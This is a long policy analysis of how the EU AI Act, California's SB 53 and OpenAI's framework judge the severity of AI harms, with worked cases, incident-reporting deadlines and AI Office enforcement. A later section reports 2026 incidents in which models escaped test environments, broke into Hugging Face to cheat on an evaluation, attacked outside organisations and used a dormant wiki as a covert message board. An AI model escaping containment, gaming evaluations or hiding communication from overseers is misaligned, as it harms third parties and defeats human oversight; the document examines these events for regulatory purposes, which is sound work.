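California may soon go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November announcement by the Governor of California, recommends mandatory state standards, independent testing, wider incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers. It also proposes a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. None of its listed recommendations concerns the figures of 50 people or $1 billion.

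OpenAI's threshold is far higher. A footnote to its Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company says it chose a high threshold so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. OpenAI is rewriting the framework but was still applying the existing version in September 2026.

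### Four cases under both kinds of test

The state laws, like the AI Act, apply to risks as well as to harm that has already happened. Each case below is therefore an outcome a provider might foresee in a scenario before releasing a frontier model. In each case, the provider is large enough for all the laws to apply.

| Case | California, New York and Illinois | OpenAI's "severe harm" | AI Act and Code |
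|---|---|---|---|
| A pathogen release kills 60 people | Meets the threshold if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon | Below the threshold | The provider must assess it as a specified systemic risk |
| A power and hospital outage in three member states causes 12 deaths and €800 million of damage | Probably below the threshold | Far below the threshold | The provider must assess it as cyber offence if an attack caused it |
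| A model mass-produces intimate images, with no deaths | Outside the definition | Outside the definition | The provider must examine it, but may drop it if older models do nearly as much |
| A slightly biased assistant has 100 million users | Outside the definition | Outside the definition | The provider must examine it, and the result depends on a comparison with older models |

The pathogen release is the clearest case of agreement between the state laws and the EU rules. It qualifies under the state laws because it kills 60 people, and their threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It qualifies under the Code because biological attack is on the fixed list. If the release killed only 40 people, it would still qualify under the Code, but it would qualify under the state laws only if at least 11 survivors were seriously injured.

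Whether a case counts can depend as much on the cause of the deaths as on their number. Suppose a laboratory uses the model to develop a vaccine, and a dangerous strain escapes by accident and kills 60 people. The model did not help anyone make a weapon, so the case falls outside the state definitions unless the model also evaded control. The Code's description of this risk, however, includes accidents.

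Sixty deaths are also far below OpenAI's threshold of "thousands". OpenAI might still take the model seriously, because one that could help someone kill 60 people might also help someone kill many more. But an assessor who wrote only "below severe harm" would omit that the case already meets the threshold in three states.

The two kinds of test give different results for the outage. At an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro, €800 million is $920 million, just under SB 53's $1 billion limit. If the euro rose above $1.25, the same outage would qualify. It would also qualify if 39 people were seriously injured in addition to the 12 who died, because the total would exceed 50. It would not matter that the victims lived in Europe, because SB 53's definition has no condition about where the harm occurs.

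The state laws also cover cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. In the earlier hospital example, ten human specialists used a model to find a flaw and then ran the attack themselves. Under SB 53's wording, that attack would not count even if it cost €2 billion, but it would count if the specialists had given the model a general goal and left it to do the rest.

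The AI Act has no such condition about human oversight. An outage across three member states fits recital 110's reference to disrupted critical sectors. The Code already treats large-scale cyberattacks as a systemic risk, but if a model caused the outage by mistake while helping to run the grid, the provider would have to examine it as a possible systemic risk.

Intimate images fail both parts of the state test. Making them is not one of the listed kinds of conduct, and they cause no deaths and little damage to property. A lawyer might argue that severe psychological harm is a "serious injury", since SB 53 uses the narrower terms "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury" elsewhere. But the list of conduct would still exclude the case unless the model, acting without human oversight, was using the images to extort money.

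The images also do not meet OpenAI's criteria, although nobody can fully retrieve them once they have spread. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a capability must meet all five criteria, so irreversible harm that falls below the company's figure for severe harm does not qualify.

The EU result offers limited protection because, as with the Grok images, a provider could show that older models do nearly as much and properly drop the risk. Neither kind of test would then cover the victims, though the EU provider would have had to consider them first.

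Bias in a popular assistant can cause large losses without meeting any threshold. If bias led the assistant to make poor financial suggestions that cost each of its 100 million users $11, the losses would total $1.1 billion. The state laws would still not apply, because the losses would come from millions of separate conversations and the model would not have done anything the laws list. Under the AI Act, the number of users and the effect on people's rights both matter. But if the previous model was equally biased and just as widely used, the provider could again leave the risk out of its assessment.

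### What the EU definition adds

A death count and a cost estimate would be only part of the EU assessment. For the outage, assuming that a cyberattack caused it, the provider would also need to do the following:

- It looks for effects on each of the five protected interests. The 12 deaths concern public health, the loss of power concerns public security, and stolen patient records would concern fundamental rights. One significant effect can satisfy the definition, but the Code requires a search across all five.
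- It traces how the impact could spread through products built on the model. If three grid operators bought different maintenance tools that all run on the same model, one flaw could reach all three.
- It identifies who would suffer. Twelve deaths among patients who depend on ventilators at home reveal a different weakness from 12 deaths in road accidents after traffic lights fail.
- It considers speed and reversibility. Engineers may restore power in two days, but a hospital that loses its only copy of a patient's scans cannot repeat them as they were.
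- It compares the model with less advanced ones. If an older model could carry out the same attack just as often, the new one adds little.
- It writes down why the effect is significant, in enough detail for the AI Office to disagree.

Only the comparison, the spread and the significant effect are conditions in Article 3(65). Neither the Act nor the Code has a separate condition about who is harmed, but a provider can hardly assess discrimination or risks to children's rights without identifying the people affected.

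SB 53's exclusion for public information compares the model with sources such as textbooks and websites, while the EU's "specific" condition compares it with weaker models. Suppose an older chatbot already gives the same dangerous help as a new one, and nobody can find this help anywhere else. The SB 53 exclusion does not apply, because the only other source is an AI model. Under the level reading of the AI Act, the new model adds nothing, so the risk might not be systemic unless it is already on the Code's fixed list.

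The state definition can therefore cover a risk that the EU definition misses. If a model working without oversight could steal $1.2 billion in one incident, it would not matter in California that an older model could do the same. In the EU, the provider would first have to decide whether the theft counted as cyber offence. If it did not, the analysis could end there because the older model could do the same.

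A more basic weakness of the EU list is that a provider can complete every item and still conclude that the effect is not significant, because nothing on the list requires a particular conclusion. The state threshold does require one for a harm of 60 deaths.

### The case for a fixed number

A fixed threshold gives people an answer they can rely on before anything goes wrong. If the threshold is more than 50 deaths, two assessors who agree that a weapon attack could kill 60 people will also agree that it meets the threshold. Under Article 3(65), they could agree on every fact and still dispute the meaning of "specific" and "Union market". *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviews over 40 regulatory documents from several jurisdictions, and one of its main criticisms is that detailed requirements for risk assessment come with too little practical guidance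 on carrying them out.

This certainty also helps employees. SB 53 protects certain staff who report that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Before risking their careers, staff need some idea of how large the danger must be, and "more than 50 people" is a better guide than "a significant impact on the Union market".

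Numerical estimates also let outsiders compare companies. If one developer estimates a 0.5% yearly chance of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and another estimates 2%, an outsider can ask what explains the gap. They would learn little from comparing a report that rates a risk "high" with one that rates it "critical". Since three states now share nearly the same definition, a developer can use one estimate for all of them.

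A company will also find it hard to understate a harm that is measured as a number. It can describe millions of biased answers as "limited" or a hospital outage as "contained", but it cannot claim that 60 deaths fall below a threshold of 51. SB 53 reinforces this by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Proving that a company misreported its own estimate of a defined event is much easier than proving that it was wrong to call a harm insignificant.

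Experience can then test the estimate. If a developer estimates a 1% yearly chance of a certain kind of attack, and such attacks occur in three of the next five years, the estimate was almost certainly too low, because the chance of three or more such years would have been about 1 in 100,000 if it were right. No record of events could refute the word "unlikely" so clearly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, similarly urges Meta to make the thresholds in its safety framework measurable.

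A numerical threshold also answers the objection that the EU approach leaves political choices about harm to private companies. A legislature that sets the threshold at 50 deaths makes the choice itself, in public, and voters can hold its members responsible. OpenAI's argument about attention also supports a threshold, because a safety team that must examine bias, privacy, manipulation and a dozen other subjects has less time for attacks that could kill thousands.

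These arguments are strong, and the EU definition does not address several of them well. A provider that reports only grades and careful prose would be asking the AI Office to accept a much less precise assessment than the provider could have supplied.

### Judgements inside the number

California's SB 53 gives a figure for severity, which the AI Act leaves open, but none for probability, the other half of the definition of risk. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", so a developer that estimates a 0.01% yearly chance of 60 deaths still has to decide whether such a small chance is material.

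Lawmakers also had to choose the figure. New York lowered it from 100 or more people to more than 50. California made a similar change during drafting, since a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the threshold as more than 100. The danger from AI did not double in that time, so the change reflects a choice about which harms deserve special rules.

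The figures also imply an exchange rate between people and money. If 50 people and $1 billion represent equal severity, each person corresponds to $20 million. The rate was $10 million under New York's original version, which used 100 people, and is $100 million on the lowest reading of OpenAI's definition, 2,000 people and $200 billion. The drafters may not have intended these comparisons, but anyone who treats the two halves of a threshold as equally severe accepts the rate it implies. The wording also gives a serious injury the same weight as a death.

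Causation is even harder to assess. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of making a pathogen from 10% to 15%, and the attacker succeeds. That increase of half could reasonably count as a material contribution. But the attack would be much harder to call a "probable consequence" of releasing the model, because even with its help the attacker would usually have failed. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the earlier version of New York's bill used that stricter phrase. Two laws with the same death threshold could therefore cover very different attacks.

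Applying a death threshold also requires deciding what counts as one incident. If six attacks on different hospitals each kill 10 people, the total is 60, but no single attack reaches the threshold. SB 53 does not define "incident", so a lawyer for the victims might argue that the attacks are one incident because one model exploited one flaw, while a lawyer for the developer might count six because the attacks had different targets and dates.

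*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes related gaps that another team found when comparing the Californian and EU incident rules. These include the lack of any way to add up related incidents that are individually below the threshold, or to give an incident more weight because the harm is irreversible. Without such weighting, a count can mislead even where it works as intended. An injury that heals in six months and one that leaves a person paralysed may both be serious, and each adds one to the total.

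California's money threshold depends on what counts as property. A destroyed transformer clearly does, and stolen trade secrets probably do, because the definition includes intangible property. Cancelled operations and lost wages are less certain. The outage could cause €800 million of economic damage but only €300 million of property damage. OpenAI's definition refers to economic damage, so its dollar figure covers a broader range of losses than California's.

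Opponents can also weaken a threshold without changing its number. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September analysis, lists changes made to address opposition to the bill, including the exclusions for public information, lost share value and federal activity. The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million. A fixed number does not determine what a company does about a harm that exceeds it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but later said it would consider releasing "high risk" models with safeguards.

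Experts sometimes summarise the thresholds inaccurately. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the Californian figure as "50 or more", so an incident with exactly 50 deaths would qualify under its summary but not under the statute. It also lists the three kinds of conduct alongside the harm, as if any one item were enough to qualify. The committee's summary mentions more than 50 deaths but omits serious injuries, although the full definition later in the same document includes them.

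Finally, a fixed number can become outdated. From January 2027 at the latest, a Californian state department must review each year whether the scope definitions, such as "frontier model", still fit the technology, but it is not required to review the harm threshold. With inflation of 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years would buy what about $744 million buys today, so the money threshold would gradually cover smaller harms, while the threshold of 50 people would stay the same.

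An attack that kills 5,000 people meets the threshold on almost any view of injuries or incidents, so the threshold is not arbitrary in every case. The judgements matter for cases close to the threshold and in choosing what to count.

### Using numbers in an EU assessment

The Code lets providers use numbers in their risk estimates and tiers, so they can combine its assessment with one based on deaths or costs. For the four specified risks, a death count can supplement the capability tiers but cannot replace them.

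A harm threshold is safest when used only to establish that a harm is significant, not to rule it out. The provider could state in its framework that it will always treat harm to more than 50 people, or more than €1 billion of damage, as significant, and that smaller figures leave the question open. The pathogen case would then immediately count as significant, and the provider could use the time saved to estimate its probability. The outage, the images and the biased assistant would each still need a reasoned finding on significance.

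A rule based on deaths or costs would establish only how large the harm is. For a risk outside the fixed list, the provider would still have to show that the harm is specific to frontier capabilities and could spread through the value chain.

Using the same figure to rule out systemic risk would be a mistake. A provider that concluded its model poses no systemic risk because no scenario exceeds 50 deaths would have skipped most of the search for risks that the Code requires. It would also have ignored harm to fundamental rights, which Article 3(65) covers whether or not anyone dies.

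Several thresholds are more informative than one. For the outage, the provider could estimate how likely each level of harm is, as in this table of invented figures.

| Outcome | Chance in a year |
|---|---|
| Any outage of this kind | 1% |
| More than 10 deaths | 0.5% |
| More than $1 billion of property damage | 0.3% |
| More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | 0.2% |
| More than 1,000 deaths | 0.01% |

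The third and fourth rows use the American figures. Meeting either figure is enough to pass the state threshold, so the yearly chance of passing it is between 0.3% and 0.5%, depending on how often both are met together. The other rows show what a single threshold would hide, including the small chance of a much greater disaster. They also reduce the temptation to put an estimate just under the threshold, at 49 casualties for example, because a slight change to the estimate would alter only one row.

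The provider should fix its counting rules before it makes the estimates, because otherwise it could choose whichever rules keep the total below the threshold. It might treat all harm from one software flaw within 30 days as a single incident, report deaths and injuries both separately and together, and convert currencies at the previous year's average rate. A team that prefers different rules could then recalculate the result.

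A provider can also set figures for harms that involve no deaths. For intimate images, it might set one level at 1,000 identifiable victims and another at the first image of a child. For the biased assistant, it might use the difference in error rates between groups. These figures would reflect the provider's own values, so it needs to give a written reason for each, and none should treat one person's lost privacy as a fraction of a death.

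OpenAI already uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for both EU and Californian law. Its definition of systemic risk includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" from building, storing or using the company's most advanced models. This wording closely follows California's, although "systemic risk" is the EU's term.

The word "includes" allows for risks that cause no casualties. A definition limited to severe harm in OpenAI's usual sense would exclude the outage, the images, and even the pathogen release that killed 60 people. Someone checking a combined document should therefore start with the risks that have no death toll and see whether the provider assessed them or gave a reason for leaving them out.

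## How incidents and the AI Office test a severity judgement

A provider judges severity from tests and scenarios before release. An incident may later show that it misjudged the harm, or the AI Office may reject its reasoning. Providers had little experience of either until the summer of 2026, when news broke that OpenAI and Anthropic models had hacked other organisations, just as the Office was gaining its enforcement powers.

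### What counts as a serious incident

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Under Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes in a briefing, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a person dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
- critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption;
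- someone infringes obligations under Union law that protect fundamental rights;
- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

A single death makes an incident "serious" under the Act's definition, even if the AI system led to it only indirectly. If a patient dies after following a chatbot's advice about a medicine, the incident falls in the same category as an attack that kills 5,000 people. The definition requires some other harms to be serious but doesn't require this of fundamental rights violations, so on a literal reading a single unlawful rejection by a biased recruitment tool would count.

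A serious incident is therefore weak evidence of a systemic risk. An older chatbot might have given the patient the same advice. Conversely, slanted election answers could be a systemic risk for years without producing a reportable incident, because nobody dies and the slant may not break any law.

DLA Piper notes that many of the terms in Article 3(49) are undefined or vague, which industry has criticised. The Commission has tried to explain them, with practical examples, in draft guidance for high-risk systems (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft's criteria for property damage include how significant the damaged property was and how permanent the damage is. For environmental damage, the draft refers to existing EU directives, which presuppose irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems.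 A model provider can borrow these criteria only by analogy, since the high-risk rules are separate and do not apply yet.

The definition, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page reproduces, also refers to an incident or malfunctioning of an AI *system*, while the reporting duty in Article 55 falls on providers of *models*. A model running with tools in a test environment probably counts as a system. It is less clear that any system has had an incident if a thief copies a model's weights from a server.

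### What the deadlines imply

Measure 9.3 of the Code gives signatories these deadlines for a first report, counted from when they learn that their model was involved:

| Deadline | Type of harm |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach |
| 10 days | Death of a person |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment |

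There is some basis for reading these deadlines as a ranking of severity. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* shows that the parallel rule for high-risk systems sets 15 days as the normal maximum and ties the reporting period to the incident's severity. The gap between 10 days for a death and 15 for a serious injury fits that reading.

The rest of the order does not follow severity. A break-in at a software company has a shorter reporting deadline than a death, though few people would call it worse. Urgency explains the order better. An intruder may still be inside the network, and other companies can fix the same vulnerability if someone warns them. After a death, a quick report cannot help the patient, and doctors may need a week to connect the death with a chatbot.

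But urgency does not explain why breaches of fundamental rights have the longest reporting deadline. At the Grok rate of about 200,000 sexualised images a day, 3 million images would appear before a provider reported on day 15, compared with 400,000 by day 2. Article 73 handles this better because it gives providers of high-risk systems only two days to report a "widespread infringement", but the Code has no equivalent. An assessor should therefore not treat the 15-day deadline as a sign that harm to rights is mild.

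The deadlines also don't depend on the number of victims, since one death and a thousand deaths both fall under the 10-day rule. But an event without casualties can have a shorter deadline than a fatal one, which supports grading speed and cascading effects alongside the number of victims.

### What the AI Office can do

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three escalating powers that the Office has held since August:

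- Under Article 91, the Office can demand documents and information, such as the Model Report.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or even to source code.
- Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply or to reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 92 matters most for severity. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two purposes for an evaluation, checking compliance and investigating systemic risks, so the AI Office can examine a risk without first suspecting that the provider broke a rule. For example, if a provider estimated in its Model Report that an attack on hospitals would cause €0.5–2 billion in damage, experts could rerun the tests on more realistic hospital software to see whether the scenario still held.

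The maximum fine of 3% under Article 101 would be €300 million for a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion. The same ceiling applies to a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A provider that hides its worst scenario from the Office can therefore be fined even if the harm never happens. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for supplying such information, which does not match the article.

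The Office prefers to start with dialogue. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. If a provider offers commitments in a structured dialogue under Article 93, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by changing their behaviour. Settling is quicker than litigation, but other providers may learn little about where the Office draws the line if it persuades one company in private that a "medium" severity rating should have been "high".

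Staffing also limits what the Office can check. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) put the Office's evaluation unit at 36 people in July. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A staff this small can repeat a few important tests, but for most risks it will have to rely on what the provider wrote.

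### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some accounts give 29 August, but Mätzler's date is the better one because he is a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

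Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 providers received requests. One set of questions concerned safety and security, the other copyright and transparency. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) explains that the Commission left some providers out because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed this in an interview.

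The preference for dialogue therefore affected who received the first formal questions. A request in August did not mean that the Office suspected the recipient, and a company that received none might have been under closer informal scrutiny.

### The laboratory incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. According to Stan, two models exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's production systems to cheat on the evaluation. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

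In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a dormant wiki as a message board, and researchers published evidence that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Stan had correctly called the Hugging Face intrusion the first documented case of its kind, but the attack on RubyGems happened about two months earlier. A provider that used public records in July to estimate the probability of such attacks would have undercounted them.

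None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone, but they exposed weaknesses in how providers build scenarios. A cyberattack scenario usually starts with a human attacker, like the ten specialists in the hospital example. At Hugging Face, the models started the attack to get a test score. Suppose the provider in the hospital example runs 5,000 long cybersecurity tests a year, and one in 10,000 ends with the model attacking an outsider. That adds 0.5 expected attempts a year to the two expected from criminals. If these attempts were equally dangerous, the yearly probability of a successful attack would rise by a quarter, from 1–5% to 1.25–6.25%, while the damage from each attack would stay the same.

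The small harm at Hugging Face is also weak evidence of how severe the harm from an escape would be elsewhere. If the models had found a hospital's network more useful for their purpose, patients could have suffered. That does not make every escape a near-disaster, but the provider needs evidence of whether a safeguard or a lucky choice of target limited the harm, because it can rely on only the safeguard again.

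#### Were the incidents reportable?

The Code's five-day category fits the Hugging Face intrusion well, but Article 3(49) does not list computer break-ins. The intrusion would qualify only if it led to one of the listed results, for instance if the models took personal data in breach of data-protection law or if the intrusion seriously harmed property. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. That is an odd result for a law about systemic risk, because whether an escape must be reported would depend on what harm the model happened to cause.

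The wiki is harder to classify. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report on it, but did not say when or under which provision. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died, infrastructure kept running and no published account identified a breach of rights law. Hennis writes for a company that sells compliance courses, but his reading of the definition is sound. He suggests that a narrow reading would have been awkward given OpenAI's public promise to disclose more. The Code also makes reporting less risky, because signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

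Events below the reporting threshold can still create duties under the Code. Hennis notes that signatories must reassess their framework or update a Model Report if near misses suggest that a risk is no longer acceptable. The AI Act does not mention near misses. A provider could therefore have to reconsider its judgement about loss of control even if it did not have to send the Office an incident report on the wiki.

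#### What the Commission did

The Commission was slow to react in public. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had been silent about the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. By 11 September the Commission's tone had changed. Cornelißen quotes its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, telling providers to "get their house in order" and adding that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

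The European Commission records that the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and self-improving AI. The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

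Officials asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions show that officials considered spread and control important. None of the reported questions was about the number of casualties or the amount of damage.

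On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission had confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By then, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings, a fine or a restriction on any model over these incidents.

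The Commission treated events in which no one died as a matter of systemic risk. It raised them with the Scientific Panel as loss of control, one of the Code's four specified risks, and pressed the companies about their risk assessments. It has not published a decision that the harm was significant under Article 3(65), so its response is better evidence of its priorities than of how it interprets the law.

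#### The research exemption

Both companies have an obvious defence, because these incidents happened during tests and Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market. According to Stanciuc, legal experts doubted in October that the Act applied to such incidents. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

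The defence depends partly on which models took part. If a model was already on the EU market, testing it again is not testing "before" release, so the exemption should not apply. The companies have a stronger case for an unreleased model, although Article 55 explicitly covers systemic risks from a model's *development*. The two provisions are hard to reconcile unless the Article 55 duty begins at some point before release, and neither specifies when. A provider that wants to be safe should assess the severity of an escape from its own laboratory before it runs the tests.

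### Whether companies and officials should make these choices

Palumbo objects that the Act leaves political choices about harm to private companies and the Commission, and the incidents make this objection more pressing. Carey's complaint about the vague definition supports it.

EU constitutional law partly supports the objection. The treaties reserve the essential elements of a policy for the legislature. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that a European authority could not delegate powers involving wide political discretion to outside bodies. Lawmakers arguably left an essential element undefined when they wrote "significant impact" without explaining it. There is also a problem of fairness, since a company may be fined for misjudging a standard that nobody stated in advance.

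The comparison with *Meroni* is imperfect because a provider that grades its own model's risks does not exercise public power over anyone else. Makers of machines and medicines also have to judge how dangerous their products are, and regulators then check those judgements. The objection is stronger against the Commission, which enforces the standard and can also clarify it through guidelines.

Defenders of the Act can reply that law limits the Commission too. Recital 169 refers to proportionality and makes all Commission decisions under the Act subject to review by the Court of Justice (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 169*). The Court has unlimited jurisdiction over penalties, so it can cancel or change a fine. Under an implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026, a provider facing a fine can also see the file and answer the preliminary findings in writing, according to the Future of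 Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Proportionality should also prevent the Commission from recalling a model when a stricter filter would be enough.

Court review protects providers better than the public. A company can go to court if it finds the Office too strict, but a citizen who finds it too lenient will often have no decision to challenge, because the Office may have accepted the company's judgement in a private dialogue. Judges may also defer to the Commission on complex technical questions, much as the General Court looked only for a manifest error by lawmakers in *Amazon v Commission*. Review is also slow. The Commission designated Amazon's store in April 2023 and the case is still on appeal, while AI companies have replaced their leading models many times since then.

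If the Commission published a short account of the severity judgements it had accepted or rejected, without trade secrets, lawmakers and voters could object to the choices. This would help more than another round of litigation. An open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, which Uuk summarises, observes that the strictest duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

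### Questions for a reviewer

An incident does not prove that a provider judged badly. If a provider correctly gives each of 30 independent scenarios a 2% chance a year, at least one will still happen in about 45% of years. A quiet year proves little either. A reviewer, whether an official, an auditor or a board member, therefore has to examine how the provider reached its judgement as well as what happened afterwards. These questions help:

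- Which harms without deaths or large costs did the provider consider, and why did it drop the ones it dropped?
- How many people would suffer, including those who never use the model, and how badly would it affect each of them?
- Does the report give probability and severity separately, and both before and after safeguards? In the Hugging Face case the test environment was itself a safeguard, and it failed.
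- Which weaker model did the provider use for comparison, and would another reasonable choice change the result? If so, the report should give both results.
- Do the scenarios include a model that acts without a human attacker, and harm that occurs before release?
- What evidence supports each grade, and did someone with no stake in the release check it?
- Has the provider used a number of deaths or a sum of money to rule a harm out?
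- What near misses has the provider recorded, and which estimates did they change? Twelve attempted escapes and an unchanged estimate may be defensible, but the provider has to explain why.
- Which event would make the provider withdraw its conclusion, and has that event already happened at another company?
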